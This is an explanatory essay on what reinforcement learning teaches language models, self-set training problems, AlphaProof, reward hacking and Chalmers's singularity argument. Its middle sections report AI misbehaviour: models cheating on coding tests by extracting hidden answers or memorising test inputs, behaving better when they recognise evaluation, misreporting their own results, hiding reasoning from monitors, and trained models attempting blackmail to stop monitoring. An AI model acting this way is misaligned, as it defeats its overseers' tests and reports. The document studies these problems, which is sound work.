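Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined what RL changed inside a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They split the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to something people can recognise. A short RL run mainly strengthened features for arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Strengthening these features by hand in the base model reproduced about 80% of RL's gain.

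Much of that gain came from better formatting. RL raised the strict score, which counted an answer only if it was in the required format, from 5% to 17.5%. A lenient score that accepted the right answer in any format changed much less. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30% to 41%, so longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat.

In another test, the base model tried 29 grade-school problems that a related model got right only after RL. It solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so these problems were never far beyond its abilities.

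### Which findings conflict

Several of these findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict. RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, because the two measure different things. Yue and colleagues' claim that the base model sometimes produces the right solutions is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that favouring the base model's most likely texts doesn't bring them out. A strict grader can also make an improvement in formatting look like an improvement in reasoning. Yue and colleagues' method partly guards against this, because a base model that often gets the format wrong can still get it right at least once in 256 attempts.

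Two studies disagree about how much of RL's gain the opening words explain. Wang and colleagues recovered nearly all of the gain with them, on the AIME as well as on easier tests, while Zhang and colleagues recovered about a third. The two groups used different base models and RL runs, and Wang and colleagues allowed almost four times as many tokens per answer. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

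The main disagreement is over whether RL without a teacher can make a model solve problems it could not solve before. It did so in the artificial language and on the logic circuits, and apparently with ProRL too, but not in the ordinary mathematics and programming runs that Yue and colleagues examined. The result most likely depends on the task and the length of training. A base model has already read solutions to most kinds of competition problem, so choosing among them brings quick rewards, and a short run may never get further than that. In the artificial language, choosing among known solutions was not enough for the hardest problems, and the easier ones gave the model an incentive to merge steps. *Select and Improve* shows that this kind of learning has limits when the missing strategy is not a combination of things the model already does.

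This evidence is hard to apply to the strongest systems because most of the models compared had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, many training runs were short, and nearly all the tests were in mathematics or programming. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, tried other tasks, comparing elaborate prompts with the "thinking" mode that Qwen3 models gain from further training. With the larger models, the prompts matched or beat that mode in arithmetic, programming and reasoning about probabilities. The prompts did worse on tasks that required taking risks or choosing between options whose payoffs kept changing. The prompted models had already had some training beyond the base stage, so the study doesn't directly test what base models can do.

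Some base models are now also trained on other models' output. Olmo's pretraining data included reasoning written by other models, and DeepSeek's included answers from OpenAI's models. If some of those models had learned to reason through RL, part of a base model's apparent ability comes from that earlier RL. A base model is therefore a poor measure of what people alone put into a system.

### Models that set their own problems

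If a model learns most during RL from problems near the limit of its ability, it needs new problems as it improves. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both write and solve the problems. Several of them, including Yue, had also worked on the sceptical pass@k study.

In each problem, the model has to work out the output of a short program for a given input, an input that would make the program produce a given output, or a program that fits some examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code to confirm that the problem is valid and to check the solution.

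As a solver, the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. As a problem-setter, it gets a reward that depends on s, the fraction of attempts in which it solves the problem:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, a problem it solves once gets a reward of 0.875, one it solves four times gets 0.5, and one it never solves gets 0. The reward is therefore highest for problems the model can barely solve, and the problems get harder as the model improves. In self-play, an equally strong opponent has much the same effect.

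Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters in this way. The models practised only on code, but their average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. Averaged over mathematics and programming, the better one scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models that had learned by RL from tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

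The title is a little misleading, because only the RL stage used no outside data. The models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and people chose the three kinds of problem, the reward rules and the programming language. The gains could also come largely from making existing abilities more reliable. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, higher average scores can't show whether the models gained new abilities.

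Researchers have since built many systems that generate their own problems, rewards or practice environments. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews these systems and lists several ways they can fail. The problems can become less varied, and faulty environments can train the model to do the wrong things. When the same process trains the solver, the problem-setter and the evaluator, all three can adapt to one another while the model's real performance stops improving. An outside check such as a Python interpreter protects against some of these failures because it returns the same result for the same code however the model changes, but it doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving.

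### AlphaProof

AlphaProof learned in a way more like AlphaZero's. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it in July, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. It combines a pretrained language model with an AlphaZero-style reinforcement learning loop and Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

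Lean has the same role here as the rules of chess had for AlphaZero. The statements left to prove are like the position on the board, and a proof step is like a move. Lean rejects invalid steps, works out what is left to prove after a valid one, and detects when the proof is complete. A search can therefore explore many lines of argument, and the network can learn from the ones that succeed. A lucky guess at the final answer is not enough, because the whole argument has to be valid. Lean also makes it practical to attempt a proof thousands of times, since a single correct attempt is easy to identify.

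Mathematics has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level, so AlphaProof needed a very large range of problems. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the system translated 80 million statements into Lean and then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning. A poor translation may change the problem, but a proof of the altered statement is still valid and can be useful practice.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems, matching a silver medallist's score. According to Nature Asia, Hubert and colleagues acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. The contest result doesn't show how much of the success came from pretraining, from RL or from the search. But the method removes two obstacles that the ordinary runs faced. It can learn from individual steps as well as final answers,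 and its huge supply of problems makes it more likely that it can always solve some of them.

Many tasks have no rule that can check the answers. Guo and colleagues could not write one that recognises good writing, so for general tasks they trained a second model to score the answers of DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They used these scores only in the last 400 training steps, because in longer runs DeepSeek-R1 began to raise its score without giving better answers.

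## Systems that satisfy the score and miss the aim

DeepSeek-R1 was reward hacking when it raised its score without giving better answers. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend and would reject. It is possible for the same reason that discoveries are, which is that the designer leaves the solution open. Selection acts only on the score, so it favours behaviour that scores well without achieving the aim as much as behaviour that achieves it.

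In a 1960 article, Norbert Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight from a war game whose rules for victory differ from what people want for their country. It might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must make certain beforehand that its goal is what they want and not just something that resembles it.

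### Why more search can make things worse

Suppose people want a program that sorts lists of numbers. Their evaluator runs each candidate on ten lists and gives a point for every output in which no number comes before a smaller one. Two of the candidates are:

- Program A, which sorts correctly except when a list contains negative numbers, as one of the ten does. It scores 9.
- Program B, which ignores the list and returns an empty one. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so it scores 10.

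The search keeps B, which is useless, and discards A, which is nearly right.

Suppose that programs like A are common, that one candidate in 1,000 works like B, and that one in 10,000 sorts every list correctly. After 100 candidates, the search has only about a 10% chance of having found a program with full marks, so it will probably return something like A. After 10,000 candidates, it has almost certainly found one. The first one it finds works like B ten times out of eleven, and a correct program found later can only tie its score.

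More search does harm here because the exploit is easier to find than a genuine solution with the same score. At first, a search can raise its score by doing the task better. Once the easy improvements run out, exploiting a fault in the evaluator may be the quickest way to raise the score further.

### Cases from artificial evolution

Something very like program B has occurred in practice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. Several involve GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program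 deleted the files, and then it and the rest of the population got perfect scores.

Simulated creatures have also evolved to score well without doing what their designers wanted. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and stiff and fell over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. Peter Krcah rewarded creatures for raising their centre of gravity, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then measured how far a creature's lowest block rose from the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung its foot into the air. Its score was nearly ten times better, and Krcah found out why only by watching it.

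Evolved systems can exploit faults in a simulator as well as faults in a score. Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, and almost immediately got near-perfect results. The evolved controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing.

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the Avida experiments, wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. After Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying,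 so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the real population instead of a test.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the stories don't show how often such things happen. The problem has also occurred in systems that evolve coding agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine once produced an agent that passed a reliability test without becoming reliable.

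### A circuit that worked where it was tested

A system can satisfy its score and still depend on conditions that nobody thought to vary. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Evolution could set 1,800 bits, which determined how 100 logic cells behaved and connected to their neighbours. The circuit had no clock, and its cells reacted roughly 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly. Thompson loaded each of 50 candidates onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. He adjusted the formula to give zero to circuits that just copied their input, because evolution otherwise got stuck on them.

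After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible error. Only 32 of its cells mattered, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held those cells at a constant value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally design digital circuits to make such effects irrelevant, but the evolutionary process selected circuits only by the measured voltage.

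The circuit worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although further evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations. The circuit did its task, and Thompson had wanted evolution to use the chip's physics freely, so this isn't reward hacking. But an engineer would also want the circuit to work on other chips and at other temperatures, and the score didn't measure that. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages.

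### Language models that cheat

Random mutation can find an exploit only by chance, but a language model can search for one because it was trained on text about software tests and how they fail.

In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

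| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement. Reward hacking therefore makes a model's abilities harder to measure, as well as making its work less trustworthy.

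Other studies found that models cheat most on hard tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts. The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A related DeepSeek model without the same reinforcement learning cheated 0.6% of the time. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, set models 20 difficult problems from large open-source projects, after removing every copy of the answers and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model still searched for an existing solution.

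Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but the experiment only observed the models after training. Gui also counts some searches through installed software as cheating, though an engineer might run them for honest reasons.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested whether more search makes the problem worse. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. The researchers measured

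gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap persisted however long they searched, and in several setups it grew. It was also larger for bigger programs, rising at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Most failures were less blatant, such as features working separately but not together, so the gap reflects unfinished work as well as deliberate exploits.

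This may explain why studies disagree about whether better models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though in each, one company's models were exceptions. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, but they would also be expected to leave less work unfinished.

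### Tests that models recognise

Some language models, like Ofria's organisms, behave differently when they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a set of tasks that made cheating tempting, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one task, telling Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A low rate of cheating on a test that a model can recognise may therefore be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

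Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a much larger warning based on this problem in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game their grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said models notice when people are testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

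The measurements support what Christiano says about grading, but his forecast needs more evidence, because a model that cheats on a programming test may not want power or be able to take it. METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, so METR thought the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

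### Whether the habit spreads

The forecast would be more plausible if learning to cheat on tests also made models misbehave in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, and in most runs the model learned to do so nearly every time. They then put it in unrelated situations, including one where it could frame a colleague and another where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Misbehavior increased after training only in the models that had learned to cheat.

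This is good evidence that the habit can spread, but it comes from one fairly old model in an artificial setting, and other language models judged most of the behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a narrower effect, in which a model that learned to hack its reward on one kind of task also did so on kinds it had not trained on.

### What helps

Fixing the evaluator usually removes the known fault. GenProg produced working repairs once researchers closed its loopholes, and Jose and Stastny found that training on a version of their problems without loopholes prevented the rise in misbehaviour. But the next fault may be just as easy to exploit. When physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model, got results that broke a different physical law, and gave up. Language-model agents also try to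 get around fixes. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after Alibaba's Qwen team blocked their usual route to answers online.

Held-out tests can reveal a gap that the training score does not show, as SpecBench's did, but only if developers leave them out of the search. If developers keep choosing the system with the best held-out score, that score becomes part of the evaluator, and selection can exploit its faults too.

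People often notice an exploit that every automatic test has missed. A geologist rejected some high-scoring maps of underground rock as absurd at a glance. Review is much harder when agents write more code than anyone can read, or describe it falsely. When peralice skimmed Fable 5.2's work, the model's convincing explanations made the grader seem to be at fault. On a closer look, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code. Developers can have another model read an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating, but Rogero warns that training an agent against such a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

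Telling a model not to cheat has had little effect. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended.

Changing the instructions during training can limit the damage from reward hacking. In some of their runs, Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved in other situations about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. This method, called inoculation prompting, may work because cheating no longer means disobeying, though researchers don't yet understand it well. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication on other models that found no measurable benefit. They tried to teach the same lesson beforehand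 by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model described reward hacking more favourably, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents.

According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

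The strongest reply to all this is that some evaluators are nearly exact. AlphaProof, for example, learned from the proof assistant Lean, which rejects arguments that merely look convincing. If the aim is a valid proof of a particular formal statement, the score matches the aim except when the checker has a bug. The formal statement can still differ from what people meant. If someone mistakenly writes a theorem about numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about them, because no such numbers exist. A mathematician can find that mistake by reading the one-line statement, however long the proof is. Nobody knows how to write a comparable statement of what makes an answer helpful or a program well designed, so people still have to judge those by tests and opinions, which a model can learn to satisfy without achieving the aim.

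## The argument that learning and evolution will pass human level

AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player, but only at Go, where the rules gave it an exact evaluator. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues more broadly that learning or artificial evolution could produce machines as intelligent as people, and that improving the same method would soon produce machines more intelligent than anyone. He sets out the argument as numbered premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

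Chalmers uses "AI" for any system at least as intelligent as an average person, judged by its behaviour. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step assumes the absence of "defeaters", which are anything that keeps people or machines from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

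### From evolution to AI, and from AI to AI+

The evolutionary argument supports the first step:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that people should be able to get a similar result much faster than evolution did, because they have intelligence and foresight and evolution had neither. He admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, and claims only that the argument makes a reasonable initial case.

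The extension argument supports the step from AI to AI+:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Premises 2 and 3 follow from this definition, so the argument depends on premise 1.

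Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but it isn't obviously extendible, meaning that improving the method would yield greater intelligence. Chalmers points out that doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar limit. Making the simulation more accurate only brings its behaviour closer to the original brain's, and adds nothing once the two match. Faster hardware would speed up the simulation, but Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence.

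He expects the other routes to be extendible. If programmers write an AI by hand, they can improve it, as they have improved almost every program ever written. If an AI comes from machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. If it comes from artificial evolution, they can improve the evolutionary algorithm and run it for more generations. If emulation comes first, he thinks it will help researchers find an extendible method.

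The definition doesn't mention that a method can be easy to improve up to some level and hard to improve after that. Samuel's checkers program improved with practice but never learned to beat masters, and Tierra produced new organisms for a while and then levelled off. The argument requires the method to still be easy to improve when it reaches human level. Chalmers thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the method became hard to improve just there. For that to happen, human intelligence would have to be close to the maximum possible, or at a peak with no easy path beyond it, or exactly at the limit of what people can build.

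That is a good reply to the view that methods simply run out of room to improve, but it is weaker if something limits the method to human level, as learning from human examples might.

### A history people were bound to see

Premise 1 of the evolutionary argument is true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Any civilisation that studies its origins will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, even if this happens on almost no others. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligence evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. People would see the same history in both cases. If the second possibility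 is true, engineers who copied evolution's method would almost certainly fail.

Whether this undermines the evolutionary argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin, creates 10 people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. You are one of these people, and you learn that you are in room 7. Two rules give different answers about the coin:

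- **The Self-Sampling Assumption** tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the people there are. You had a 1 in 10 chance of being in room 7 if the coin landed heads, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely.
- **The Self-Indication Assumption** adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people in them. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number brings the odds back to even.

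Under self-sampling alone, the fact that people evolved is not evidence for or against the view that intelligence evolves easily, because everyone who evolved sees the same thing. Self-indication favours that view by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts self-indication should hold the view even if the other evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. Self-indication also makes a person certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, if they start by giving the idea any nonzero probability. Many people find such conclusions too strong to draw from so little evidence.

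Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that counts under self-sampling too. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, so clever animals on other branches of the tree of life are evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. So evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

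This evidence is limited in two ways. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from a shared ancestor, so nervous systems themselves could have been a fluke. Also, no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although people may have prevented this by driving their closest relatives extinct and taking over the niche.

The timing of evolution gives another clue to how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. A "hard step" is one that would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. People appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. If intelligence required seven hard steps, about 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets where it evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did. If it required 100, the figure would be about one in five billion. So intelligence probably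 didn't require hundreds of hard steps. But the calculation can't show how unlikely each step was, because on planets where evolution succeeds in time, a step that would average a trillion years takes about as long as one that would average 20 billion.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument survives with moderate support. Chalmers largely agreed in a 2012 reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*. He was sympathetic to self-indication and accepted the evidence from octopuses, but his doubts led him to rank evolution behind brain emulation as an argument for AI. This weakens the connection between the two steps, because emulation is the one artificial route he doesn't consider extendible.

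### What it would cost to run evolution again

Even if evolution wasn't especially lucky, repeating it might take more computing power than people will ever have. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate every nervous system that has existed. They start with the 10¹⁹ insects alive today and assume each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating a neuron takes from about one operation per second in the crudest models to about 10¹⁰ in very detailed ones. Evolution has worked on nervous systems for up to a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds.

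Multiplying these figures gives between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need a speed of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to perform them in a year, but the factors they list give 10³⁴ for the low end.

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, who published a long report on AI timelines in 2020 while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It uses different factors but gives nearly the same total as the cheapest version of Shulman and Bostrom's:

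| Factor | Shulman and Bostrom, crudest neuron model | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at one time | 10¹⁹ insects, with a tenfold allowance for other animals | 10²¹, typically as simple as a tiny worm |
| Operations per second for each animal | 10⁵ | 10⁴ |
| Operations per second for all animals | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Seconds of evolution | 3 × 10¹⁶ | About 10¹⁶ |
| Total operations | 3 × 10⁴¹ | About 10⁴¹ |

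The close agreement is partly luck, since Cotra assumes about ten times as many animals but only a tenth as much computation for each.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Cotra's figure, 10⁴¹, is 200 trillion times as large. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If that continued, a training run would reach 10⁴¹ operations around 2049. Shulman and Bostrom had expected this to take more than a century, because they assumed that computers would get ten times faster every 6.7 years and that buying more of them would help only a little. Since then, companies have spent far more on chips than Shulman and Bostrom allowed for. But the spending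 can't keep growing at this rate for another two decades unless AI earns enormous sums.

The estimate is better read as a loose upper bound than as a forecast, because natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as defences against parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Engineers could score intelligence directly and give their populations steadily harder tests. They could also use gradients, which extract far more information from each trial than selection does.

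Nobody knows how much all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would leave the task at 10³⁶ operations, far out of reach, while saving 15 would bring it down to 10²⁶, fewer than Grok 4 used.

The figure could also be too low. It covers nervous systems but not the bodies and surroundings in which they developed, which a simulation would also have to compute. And if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, reliably evolving it again would take many times the computation needed to simulate one Earth.

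Cotra gave the evolution figure only a tenth of the weight in the 2020 forecast. In 2022 Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, for reasons that had little to do with evolution. The success of language models has since made the figure less relevant. They do much of what only people could do a few years ago, after training that used a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ operations. But they learned from text that people wrote, so they start from the products of human intelligence, which evolution had to produce first. Their success shows that developers don't need to repeat evolution, but not how much computation it would take for intelligence to arise without people to learn from.

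### Does complexity theory rule out extendible methods?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) raises a very general objection to the extension argument. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, he claims that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. For example, a computer can easily check that a delivery route visits every address within a given distance, but no one knows a fast way to find such a route in every case. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast general solution.

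McDermott's theorem assumes that each round of improvement yields a program that can quickly solve every problem, up to a certain size, from one of the hardest classes in NP, and that this size increases each round. If P and NP are different, no method can keep producing such programs indefinitely.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI, replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require this. They agreed that P and NP probably differ, but argued that a program would only have to improve until it vastly outperformed people, who can't quickly solve every large problem of this kind either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott accepted their reply.

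Go shows the difference between playing perfectly and playing better than people. Under some versions of its rules, the time needed to find perfect moves provably grows exponentially with the size of the board. People don't play perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero could beat them without playing perfectly either.

McDermott also objected, in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, that no method can be extended without limit, and that a series of ever smaller improvements may never pass some fixed level. Chalmers replied in 2012 that getting from AI to AI+ doesn't take an unlimited series, and that "small finite extendibility is enough" for that step. This seems right, although by his definitions even a small extension has to go from the intelligence of an average person to beyond that of the most intelligent one.

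These replies show that complexity theory doesn't rule out extendible methods, but they give no evidence that one exists. Genewein and colleagues describe one that exists in theory, an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, updates these weights as it observes the world, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it, and they get better with more computing power. Nothing in the method limits it to human level, so it is extendible in principle. It isn't easy to improve in practice, however, because brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain.

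### Past human level, or far past it

The last step of Chalmers's argument, from AI+ to AI++, comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

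This depends on an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Machines that start at human level pass it in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion.

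In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the second case is closer to the truth. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to the approval of more than 40 new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip grew 18-fold. Thorstad holds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so machines that do research will face it too.

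He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. Fast growth also often fades. A model from 1960 fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad points out that Chalmers offers little evidence for proportionality. Chalmers's main example is that Alan Turing, whose design abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's, helped bring about the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. This is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. The example also equates design skill with intelligence, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been just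 as intelligent and designed no computers.

Thorstad is less convincing when he argues from chess and Go, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in Elo ratings. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the odds. Whether returns are diminishing therefore depends on the scale used. Chalmers himself had warned that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, such as its logarithm, on which it fails.

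Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but doubt that this will slow AI progress for long. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes decades. A company whose AI systems could do research might get 18 times as many within hours by taking chips from other work. They estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the number of AI researchers a company can run would grow 18-fold in about 15 months.

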